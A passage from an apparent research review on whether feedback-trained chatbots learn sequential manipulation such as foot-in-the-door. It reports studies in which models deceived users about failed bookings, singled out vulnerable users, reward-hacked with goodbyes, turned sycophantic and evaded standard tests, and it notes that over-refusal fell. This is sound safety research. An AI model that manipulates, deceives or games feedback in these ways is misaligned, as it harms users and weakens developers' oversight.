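Here *Q\**(*h*,*a*) is the return from giving reply *a* and then continuing as well as possible, and *V\**(*h*) is the return from the best reply available. In the two-turn example with no discounting, the small request has a return of 1.27 and the plain answer has a return of 1.20, so their advantages are 0 and −0.07. A trainer who uses these advantages as scores and sets γ to 0 will teach the model to make the small request, although a rater who judged each reply on its own would have scored the plain answer 0.05 higher.

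Knox and colleagues prove that when the best reply in every situation scores exactly 0, as with true advantages, the discount factor has no effect on which policy is best. They apply this to ChatGPT and similar systems, whose developers, they argue, gave no reason for setting the discount factor across turns to 0. If raters look ahead, that setting doesn't harm the model's long-term performance, but it doesn't protect against sequential tactics either. Raising the discount factor wouldn't necessarily help. In their simulations, training with a high discount factor on imperfectly learned advantages sometimes arbitrarily biased the policy towards ending a task or never ending it.

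*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. But it left deep learning to future work, and Knox and colleagues ran their simulations in small grid worlds. It remains uncertain how far ahead people look when they rate chat replies.

Even raters who look ahead may not favor the tactic. To reward a petition for the donation it makes possible, a rater would have to expect the donation request, know that signing makes people more likely to agree, and approve of the result. Most people probably don't know that signing has this effect, and someone who did might well mark the petition down as a trick. Raters are more likely to make the mistake of imagining a better conversation than the one that follows. A rater might approve of the petition because they expect it to lead to advice about volunteering,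 while the model has learned to follow signatures with a request for $20. That sequence is unplanned, because the rater didn't foresee the donation request.

Developers can simulate the later turns instead of relying on the rater's guess. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), annotators chose between a clarifying question and a direct answer by which one eventually led to the answer they expected. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage unnecessary questions. A rule like this would also reject a small request that made no difference to the outcome.

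### Labels that measure what happens next

A label for a single reply can depend on what the user does later. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for Chai, an app with chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. One type of label marked a reply as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages afterwards. The app then generated four candidate replies at each turn and showed the one with the highest score. With a reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies, conversations were about 51% longer on average than with no reward model. Setting *K* to two worked better than setting it to one, but higher values didn't help further.

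If a reply is rewarded when the user sends at least two more messages, it also gets credit for what happens after the chatbot's next reply, whatever discount factor the developer uses. Suppose 75% of people respond to a small request and 60% to a plain answer, because a yes-or-no question invites a response. If 60% of those who respond also answer the chatbot's next message, the small request averages a score of 0.45 and the plain answer 0.36.

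But this label rewards continued conversation rather than donations. If the next message asks for $20 and only 40% of people answer it, the small request drops to 0.30, below the plain answer. A continuation label therefore discourages any tactic whose target request makes people leave. It suits staged disclosure of personal information much better, because every question invites an answer that can be used to ask a more intimate question.

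Such a label might favor replies that express romantic interest or claim sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, allowing for how far along the conversation already was. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. Users and chatbots also seemed to escalate together. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same.

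A label that recorded whether the user continued would have rewarded these messages even if they did not cause the longer conversations. Moore and colleagues point out that romantic talk could result from heavy use as well as cause it. The logs also come from 19 people who came to harm, who are not typical users. They show what a reward model could learn from this label, but not that any company's model learned it.

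Other methods judge a reply using only the person's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its reply with and without that message in view. If someone complains, "I said YES or NO only", the words that broke the instruction become less probable when the complaint is in view, and training discourages them. A cheerful "Sure, done" would probably count in favor of the petition reply. The signal wouldn't include the donation, but it would directly reward getting the small agreement, and the model can learn the rest separately.

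A sequence that begins with a small request is planned if that request is rewarded for what happens after the next reply, which is possible when the label depends on how the conversation continues. When the reward depends on only one message, the small request is rewarded only for the person's immediate yes, so the sequence is unplanned.

### Histories that change with the model

Developers often train a model on conversation histories from its latest version. If that version asks people to sign petitions more often, the next version is trained on more replies to people who have just signed. This doesn't by itself raise the score of the petition request, but it strengthens whatever the model does after someone signs.

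Filtering training examples by a fixed score threshold can add to this. Nie and colleagues kept the best of several candidate replies for training only if its score passed a threshold. They also found that models of user behavior gave too much weight to how satisfied the person was in earlier turns. This error cancels out when a developer compares replies to the same history, but not when the developer applies a fixed threshold, so conversations in which the person has just happily agreed to something could supply more than their share of examples.

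Models also copy patterns from the conversation history. In one experiment, Meta's researchers removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. This shows a habit can grow without any reward for it. But repeating an emoji is much simpler than making a second request that depends on the answer to the first.

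Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the wider problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behavior. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. Changing readers may be undesirable, but the incentive to do it stays hidden as long as the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it.

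Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to see which methods reveal such incentives. In one, a system predicts two random numbers that are 0 on average, so the best prediction for both is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other at the next step. A system fails if it gives a worse prediction now to make its next task easier.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

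| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Cooperating is therefore like the small request, which loses 0.05 now and gains 0.12 later. A learner with γ = 0 should defect every time, and the ordinary algorithms almost always did.

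Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still updated itself with γ at 0, but many now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Population-based training also made systems fail the prediction test.

Selecting learners over many rounds is only part of the explanation, because the failures also occurred when selection used a single round's score. Each learner's past moves affect its later scores. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. A single round's score can therefore favor the cooperator, even though any learner would do better in that round by defecting.

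Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without selection between learners, learning to cooperate instead of defect. The learner couldn't see its previous move, and it usually repeated that move. Its estimate for cooperating therefore came mostly from rounds after it had cooperated, and its estimate for defecting mostly from rounds after it had defected, which made cooperating look better than it was. This happened in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the learner started with a particular memory and state.

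A chat reward model's input normally includes the conversation so far, so the Q-learning result applies mainly when that input lacks something important, such as goodwill the chatbot built up in an earlier session. Population-based training is the closer comparison, because companies also choose between versions of a model, and each version's users have already been exposed to its earlier replies.

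### Swapping contexts

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner inherits the results of its last move. Cooperating then raises a competitor's score. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level without selection. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with replacement after every round, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

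Meta's human comparisons before launch used a similar idea. At each turn, annotators saw one reply from the old model and one from the new model, and the system continued the conversation from a randomly chosen reply, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. Nie and colleagues did this so that the conversation history wouldn't favor either model. Random selection also keeps a model that makes a small request from getting all the benefit when the person later says yes.

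Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation, where a recommender chose articles for ten types of users. Users became more interested in a topic whenever they saw it in the top position, and they came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce either change. Krueger and colleagues think the copies of the simulation had grown too different, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. Conversations with real people differ from each other at least as much as those copies did.

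Training on another version's histories would partly break the loop, but companies have a commercial reason to avoid it. In an A/B test at Meta, a model trained on histories from the latest version had 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on those from older versions.

If a developer never selects between versions of a model, changing conversation histories mostly amplify the model's existing habits, and the resulting sequence of replies is unplanned. The sequence becomes planned once selection favors versions whose earlier replies lead to better results later.

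### Releases chosen by how many people come back

Meta compared its new models in week-long tests of engagement, and some companies choose between versions this way continuously. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system for improving the instructions given to Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In each cycle, an AI agent studies thousands of conversations and proposes changes, clinicians review one to three candidates, and the company tests them on real users. The main measure is the share of users who return the next day. *SAGE* defends this measure partly by arguing that people have to come back before anyone can measure a longer-term clinical benefit.

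Ash's instructions include its conversational strategies, so one edit can change the chatbot's behavior over many turns. This makes choosing between versions a stronger form of selection than it normally is. An agent that has read the transcripts can also propose a complete sequence of steps, and a single test is then enough to select it.

Selecting on return visits can favor different behavior from selecting on single replies. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models on new Chai users over 30 days, with these increases over having no reward model:

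| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 percentage points. The label that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least, so a company choosing a model to release based on retention would have picked a different one than a company choosing based on conversation length.

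These tests are too imprecise to detect a rare tactic. With 10,000 users in each group, 20% of whom normally return, a difference has to reach about 1.1 percentage points to be statistically significant. A tactic that appears in 1% of conversations, and raises the return rate of those users from 20% to 22%, adds only 0.02 points to the group's overall rate. If it appeared in every conversation, it would add 2 points, and the test would probably detect it.

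Ash also has a safeguard. Before considering retention, the company rules out any candidate that does worse on offline checks for safety or sycophancy. This should stop openly harmful instructions, but a sequence of individually acceptable replies could pass both checks.

A sequence of replies that persists because it brings people back has the same effects as a planned one, even if each weight update was based only on the reward for a single reply and nobody at the company noticed the sequence.

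### Scripts the model already knows

The formula in the two-turn example multiplies the starting model's odds, so a reply that the starting model never gives will still have a probability of zero. A model that has learned a fundraising script from human text can already produce it, so ratings can make the script more common without teaching the connection between its steps.

*EvoEmo* (2025) optimized model sellers for their own payoff over several turns of price negotiation, and the sellers used manipulative tactics. The paper says the capability came from the pretrained model and the motive from the payoff. The result doesn't show that ratings of single replies would be enough to teach these tactics, because the payoff came from the whole negotiation.

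Some manipulation needs no such motive. Yue and colleagues also observed models manipulating without being prompted to. But human text contains far more ordinary help than manipulation, and training a model to imitate good replies should favor the help. A model that has read a manipulative script can use it, but would use it often only if some other influence favored it, such as raters who like its individual lines or a company that instructs the model to raise donations.

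When a model copies a script, the script's writer did the planning, and the model may only be continuing a familiar pattern. A capable model could also plan its own tactics during a conversation. Its training text describes the foot-in-the-door technique. Rewarding each reply only for itself gives the model no reward for using the technique across turns, but it doesn't remove what the model learned about it.

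### Ratings from the people who stay

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from people who are still in the chat and choose to click. Someone who feels pushed by a request for $20 may close the window without rating the reply.

In the two-turn example, 22.2% of people accept the target request after a plain answer, and the request's true average rating is 0.455. If everyone who accepts leaves a rating but only half of those who refuse do, the recorded average rises to about 0.554. This is just above the 0.55 for not asking, so the model would learn to ask everyone. Missing ratings can therefore teach a model to be pushy without teaching it a sequence of steps.

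To favor the sequence, missing ratings also have to raise the small request's score. Suppose that a quarter of the people who dislike being asked for a signature leave without rating, while everyone who gets the plain answer rates it. The petition's recorded score rises from 0.60 to about 0.67, which beats the plain answer's 0.65. If dissatisfied people leave equally often in both cases, the plain answer stays ahead. It seems plausible, though, that an unwelcome request drives away more people than a mediocre answer does.

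Timing can distort the ratings further. Nie and colleagues found that people typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots tend to say flattering things such as "thank you". Over longer periods, the mix of users can also change. In the recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, one type of user usually dominated after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built this possibility into the simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how fast it would happen in practice. But if people who dislike small requests stop using a chatbot, its remaining users will rate such requests more favorably.

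Statistical corrections may help. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses two problems, that a missing thumbs-up doesn't necessarily mean dislike and that the people who respond aren't a random sample. Its method estimates which group each unlabeled example probably belongs to and uses that estimate in training the reward model. Such estimates can correct for differences visible in the data, but they are less reliable if people leave for reasons that don't show in the conversation.

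The bias can also run the other way, since annoyed people may be especially likely to click thumbs-down. It largely disappears when a company pays people to rate every reply, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers, because they keep rating even when a request annoys them. Missing ratings are therefore mainly a problem for products that learn from their own users. Any sequence that results is unplanned, because the petition request benefits when its critics don't rate it, not from the donation that follows.

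## What models trained on user and rater feedback have learned

The charity example shows what training could reward, but its ratings are invented. Several teams have trained chat models on feedback from real or simulated users, or have checked which conversations people rate highly. Most of the behaviors they found improve ratings within a single reply. One experiment with simulated users comes closer to a multi-step tactic, because an early reply changes what the simulated user does next, which affects a later rating.

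### Advice that pays off one reply later

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in four settings. In two of them, the model gave only one reply per conversation, either as a therapist talking to people tempted by things like gambling or theft, or as a general assistant answering political questions. In the other two, it gave up to two replies, either dealing with a failed booking or advising people who were unsure whether to try something risky.

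A typical person in the advice setting is stressed at work and asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the chatbot's first reply, another language model estimates how likely the person is to try bingo, and the simulation uses that estimate to decide at random whether they do. The researchers set up the simulation so that people who try bingo enjoy it. They tell the chatbot about the experience, and their good mood can raise their rating of its second reply.

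The simulated users rated each reply from 1 to 10, but the training labels applied to whole conversations. Williams and colleagues pooled the ratings within each conversation, then labeled every reply in the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and every reply in the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels with a version of KTO. They describe the pooled score as a sum in one place and as an average in another, which would matter if conversations varied in length, but those in the advice setting all seem to have had two replies.

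An invented example shows how the second rating can affect the first reply's label. Suppose half of the chatbot's first replies are neutral and half are encouraging, and people rate both kinds equally. The risky activity is tried by 30% of people after neutral advice and 80% after encouragement. If all the top-scoring conversations come from people who tried it, about 73% of the first replies with a thumbs-up are encouraging. If all the lowest-scoring conversations come from people who didn't, only 22% of the first replies with a thumbs-down are encouraging. If each reply's label depended only on its own rating, both figures would be 50%.

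In the experiment, training greatly increased how often people took the risky action, and the chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Each round used 160 starting messages per environment, so only ten conversations per environment got each label. Telling the two opening replies apart in the earlier two-turn example took thousands of conversations. Far fewer were enough here, probably because the simulated effects were large and only conversations at the extremes were labeled.

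The later rating may not have caused all of this change. The simulated users disliked replies that felt scripted or refused to engage, so they may have rated warm encouragement higher immediately. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a second copy of the model, labeling each reply only by its own rating.

The chatbot also influences the person only once, then benefits from their good mood. It has nothing to ask for in its second reply, so the advice isn't a full sequential tactic. The experiment is decent evidence that pooled ratings can reward a reply for changing what someone does later, but it doesn't show that a model would learn to combine two moves, such as asking someone to sign a petition and then asking them for a donation.

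Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to reliably lead to better ratings. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge from plausible conversations, not to estimate how often it does. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their optimization method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. Noise from sharing one label across ten replies may also have contributed.

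In the booking setting, the chatbot's instructions stated that users couldn't see error messages. After training, it often told people that a failed booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filtering model could see the error and had explicit instructions that hiding it was deceptive, but it still let many of these conversations through. Mentioning bad weather is ordinary, like asking someone to sign a petition, and it is hard to object to without considering what it achieves.

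### Learning whom to influence

Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only some users reward bad behavior. In the therapy setting, they made as few as 2% of users vulnerable. The chatbot saw notes suggesting that these users were gullible or depended on it too much. They gave high ratings when it encouraged their harmful habits, while everyone else gave high ratings when it discouraged such habits. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior among the vulnerable users and behaved well with the rest.

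The model learned to treat vulnerable users differently even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, half of the users were vulnerable, and the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to treat the two groups differently even faster in this version, perhaps because it had been more careful with people described as gullible.

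The foot-in-the-door technique seems to persuade some people and put off others, so a model could learn from ratings which people to use it on.

In another version, the chatbot had no notes and both kinds of users sent the same opening messages, so it could tell them apart only by how they responded to its first reply. After training with equal numbers of each kind, 75% of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. A fundraising chatbot that asks for $20 only after someone has agreed to sign a petition would need a similar ability. But the model may just have reacted to what users wrote. The result doesn't show that it chose its first reply to find out who was vulnerable.

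The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before answering. When replying to a man addicted to methamphetamine, the model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". When replying to a woman who was overspending, it wrote that it wanted her to depend on it. These statements sound like plans for many future conversations, although training had rewarded only one reply at a time.

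The model's descriptions of long-term plans are weak evidence of planning. The model had not written out its reasoning during training, and in this test it was repeatedly asked to find deeper motives for its goals. Williams and colleagues think it had learned to justify behavior that training rewarded, which they call motivated reasoning. If so, a model could describe a long-term plan even though no reward ever depended on the plan working.

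Standard tests would probably not have flagged these models. Scores on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test often barely changed after training. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. A tactic that depends on an earlier message as well as on the type of user would be even less likely to appear in such tests.

### Goodbyes and longer conversations

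In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues describe how Meta trained models on the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a reply from its assistant, Meta AI. Users add one to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, each consisting of up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether it got a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a different weight on predicted hearts but the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

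| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 28% increase is about 19% to 37%. This calculation assumes the prompts are independent, but one person can leave several hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to someone who was still typing. However, the goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% increase in hearts. If replies containing "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably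 came from the model's more cheerful tone.

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. A small request usually comes at the end of a reply, often as a question, so rewarding hearts would probably discourage a chatbot from asking for a signature. The reward in Baldo and colleagues' single-reply runs had the opposite effect, and their counseling model learned to ask several questions at once.

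Saying goodbye too early is what we would expect from training that doesn't count later hearts toward a reply's reward. Ending a conversation gives up the chance of more hearts, but this doesn't lower the reward for the goodbye. If training had also credited each reply for later hearts, ending a conversation early would have reduced the reward. The same change would also have allowed training to reward a reply for setting up a later one.

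Han and colleagues found that, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions among real users. They recommend using this score, together with other checks, to decide whether to release a new version. Because the prompts are fixed, the score doesn't measure how a version's earlier replies affect what people write next. A company that relied on it would be less likely to select for multi-step tactics than one that compared versions by how many users came back.

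Rewarding single replies can also increase how much people use a chatbot, as Nie and colleagues found with their social chat models. Annotators either talked to a character and judged its replies after every turn, or read an existing conversation and judged the last reply. They often judged which of two replies was more engaging. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fixed the conversation history and optimized only the final reply, because simulating whole conversations would have added complexity.

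Meta then compared each new version with the current one in seven-day tests on real users. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both of the company's main measures. "Breadth", or how regularly people used the chatbots, rose by up to 8.8%. "Depth", or how much people used them if they used them at all, rose by up to 19.4%.

Rating replies one at a time can teach a model either to end conversations or to keep them going, depending on what the ratings reward. Hearts often mark a pleasant ending, while Meta's annotators looked for engaging replies. In both cases, training credits each reply only for itself.

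The gains in depth aren't good evidence of multi-step tactics, because the models also improved in more ordinary ways. On user traffic, they went from refusing over 20% of harmless requests to refusing under 5%. They also lectured people less and could send pictures. The drop in refusals alone would probably hold people's interest longer.

A multi-step tactic could still have gone unnoticed, because the researchers tracked features such as length, lists, emojis, refusals and tone, nearly all of which describe a single reply. They also used the predicted chance that the user would write back within ten minutes to help choose training examples. That could favor replies that invite an answer, but it doesn't account for anything that happens after the chatbot's next reply. However, these were social chatbots, so they had no obvious request to work toward, such as a $20 donation.

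Version 12, the only one that failed, shows that a high reward isn't enough. The reward model based on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%, but depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Meta's researchers concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the reward model. They decided to keep this rate below 65% in future, which also limits how far a model can exploit any mistaken preference for small requests.

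### Approval that comes before the consequences

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a chatbot becoming more sycophantic after its developer added user feedback to its training. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and started withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

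OpenAI attributes the change to several updates that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the updates together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so we don't know how much of the change they caused.

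OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a statement published a few days later, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

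None of this required multiple steps, since flattery can earn a thumbs-up in a single reply. But the favorable user tests are relevant to multi-step tactics, because a company that compares model versions by users' immediate approval could also miss a tactic that people like at first and regret later.

Data from another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, suggest that people do sometimes approve first and regret later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for three ways a conversation with Claude could disempower people. It could lead them to believe false things, make their moral judgments for them, or make their personal decisions, for instance by writing the exact message to send to a partner. In 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common kind of severe case, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000.

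The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. But the thumbs-up rate was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values on Claude's advice. In a group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude wrote or helped write, and many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

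These two results don't show how the same people felt before and after. The researchers often identified the second kind of case from expressions of regret, so lower ratings were to be expected. Most people who regret a message probably don't return to the conversation to report it, so their earlier thumbs-up remains in the data. Someone who agrees to give $20 a month could similarly rate the chatbot highly that day and change their mind when they see their bank statement.

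Waiting for the consequences before collecting ratings doesn't always reveal the harm. When people had clearly adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, their approval stayed above average, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs. Most of them still held the beliefs. Likewise, someone who doesn't know that signing a petition made a donation request harder to refuse has no reason to give a lower rating to the reply that requested the signature or the one that requested the donation.

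In most conversations with potential for distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users asked Claude to confirm an idea, it agreed, and they built on its answer. In most conversations about moral judgments and personal decisions, the distortion stayed at about the same level. These proportions are rough because Sharma and colleagues estimated them from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

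Growing agreement is a pattern across turns, but it doesn't require early replies that help a later request succeed. If people reward Claude for agreeing with whatever they have just written, each reply can go slightly further than the last without any planning. The study is observational, so it can't show whether ratings caused the pattern, and users did much of the escalating themselves.

Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the reward models used in training Claude. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 final replies to each. Choosing the reply the reward model scored highest barely changed how often the final reply was disempowering. For comparison, they also tried always choosing a disempowering reply when there was one, and always avoiding one when possible.

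On these prompts, the reward model, which Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless replies highly, neither reproduced the users' apparent preference nor corrected for it. This fits OpenAI's explanation that direct user feedback can push a model toward behavior that its main reward signal had been limiting. But the test selected only the last reply of an existing conversation, so it can't show whether the reward model would give higher scores to earlier replies that set up the last one.

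### Choosing each reply for its effect on beliefs

Some researchers have selected replies for how well they persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with chat models that tried to change their minds. Participants reported their views before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

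The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted, at each turn, how much the conversation would change the person's views. In later experiments, a chat model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The chat model's weights didn't change, so any gain in persuasion came from selecting among its replies.

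Like the method of Jiang and colleagues, this selection may have favored replies for their later effects, even though it worked on one reply at a time. Participants gave their views only before and after the conversation, so the training signal for an early turn probably came from the final result. A reply could then score highly because it tended to lead to a persuasive conversation, even if it persuaded nobody by itself.

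For open models with only basic chat training, selecting replies this way shifted people's views by a further 2.32 percentage points. The smallest model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more similar replies, which leaves less to choose from.

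Across the experiments, models persuaded people more when they made more factual claims. In the open models, selecting replies added 1.15 claims per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. This doesn't look much like a sequential tactic, because a model can fill a reply with factual claims at any turn, without preparation.

The extra claims probably don't explain the whole gain. When the researchers compared different instructions to the models, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The selected replies may have contained better arguments or fitted the person's last message more closely, or an earlier reply may have prepared people for a later one. The researchers measured the number and accuracy of claims, which isn't enough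 to tell these explanations apart.

Another result is slight evidence against the idea that persuasion depends on a particular order of moves. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. If the order of moves had made those conversations succeed, imitating them should have helped more. But some of them probably succeeded because the person was easy to persuade.

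The researchers also told some models to use deep canvassing, where a canvasser asks about someone's experiences and listens without judgment before trying to change their mind. This gradual approach persuaded people less than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best.

These results concern political opinions, not the actions that foot-in-the-door is meant to produce. Nobody in the study had to give money or agree to a favor, so there was no small commitment for a later request to build on. A more relevant test would use the same selection method with a reward model that predicted donations. It could favor a petition request if signing made people more likely to give.

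### What a direct test would need

None of these studies trained a model on ratings of single replies and then counted how often it made a small request before a larger one. The studies that optimized replies each have some of what such a test would need:

| Study | Source of the feedback | Could later turns affect the credit for an earlier reply? | What could people go on to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
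| Williams and colleagues, advice setting | Simulated users | Yes, through pooled ratings | Try something risky |
| Han and colleagues | Users of Meta AI | No | Add a heart |
| Nie and colleagues | Annotators and users of social chatbots | Only through data selection and the choice of version | Keep chatting |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Paid participants | Probably, through the predicted change in views | Change their political views |

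The advice setting would be the easiest to adapt. The chatbot could raise money for a charity, with a free petition as one possible first reply and a $20 request as one possible second reply. Simulated users would rate both replies and decide whether to give. Their chance of giving would depend on whether they had signed the petition, ideally based on results from real people. If a language model decided freely instead, it might reproduce the textbook result because its training text describes the foot-in-the-door technique.

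Researchers could then train one copy of the model on each reply's own rating and a second on the conversation's total rating, much as the MONA experiments compare short-sighted and ordinary training in other tasks. A third copy would also be trained on the total, but in a simulation where signing doesn't affect the chance of a donation.

If the second copy used the full sequence much more often than the other two, the likely reason would be the effect of signing. The researchers would also have to make willingness to sign unrelated to willingness to give for the third copy, which could otherwise still gain by using the petition to find likely donors.

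The count should come from new conversations and include small requests that the model doesn't follow with a larger one. A model that asks everyone for signatures and rarely mentions money has learned something different from one that asks for $20 mainly after someone agrees to sign. Researchers would also need to test the finished model on real people, with and without the petition.

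## Detecting sequential tactics in transcripts

A transcript can show that a chatbot asked for a signature and then for $20, but not whether signing made the person more willing to give, or whether the chatbot asked for money because the person had signed. Ordinary safety tests probably won't help much, since the sycophancy and toxicity tests that Williams and colleagues ran often barely detected the manipulation their training had produced. The usual starting point is to label what each message does, then look at the order of the labels.

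### Labeling single messages

In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 chats between pairs of online workers, in which one worker tried to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Research assistants labeled each of the persuader's sentences in 300 of the chats, using labels for ten persuasion strategies and for other kinds of sentences. One of the strategies was foot-in-the-door, which means making a small request first so that the person is more likely to agree to a larger one later.

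Some sentences with this label don't fit the definition. Two of the paper's examples are "sometimes even a small help is a lot" and a statement that $1 a day can feed a child for a month. Neither is a first request that prepares for a second. The label seems to cover almost anything that makes a small donation sound worthwhile.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to assign the labels. It was right for 74.8% of sentences, but its macro F1 score, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, was only 59.6%. It sometimes mistook foot-in-the-door for a logical appeal, as with "Even five cents can help save children's life." Showing the classifier the other person's previous message raised its accuracy from 74.3% to 74.4%. Context should help more than that in identifying a label that depends on an earlier request, although one message may not go back far enough.

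Finding a whole sequence is harder than labeling one sentence. An auditor has to recognize a small request, the person's agreement to it and the target request that follows. If a classifier gets each of these right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 42% of the time.

Newer language models can process more of the conversation, but their labels often differ too. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, used three open models to relabel all 10,600 persuader turns in the same chats. Each model received up to five earlier turns as context and assigned one of 41 strategies or a label for things like greetings. All three labels matched for only 34.1% of turns. An expert confirmed 84 of 100 labels from the main model, but seeing those labels probably made the expert more likely to agree.

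The main model found foot-in-the-door in only 45 turns and door-in-the-face in 17. When a tactic is this rare, most of a detector's flags can be false. If 1% of conversations contained the tactic, and a detector flagged 80% of those and 5% of the others, only about 14% of the flagged conversations would contain it. Moore and colleagues, who used a language model to label the logs of people harmed by chatbots, recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to choose messages for humans to read.

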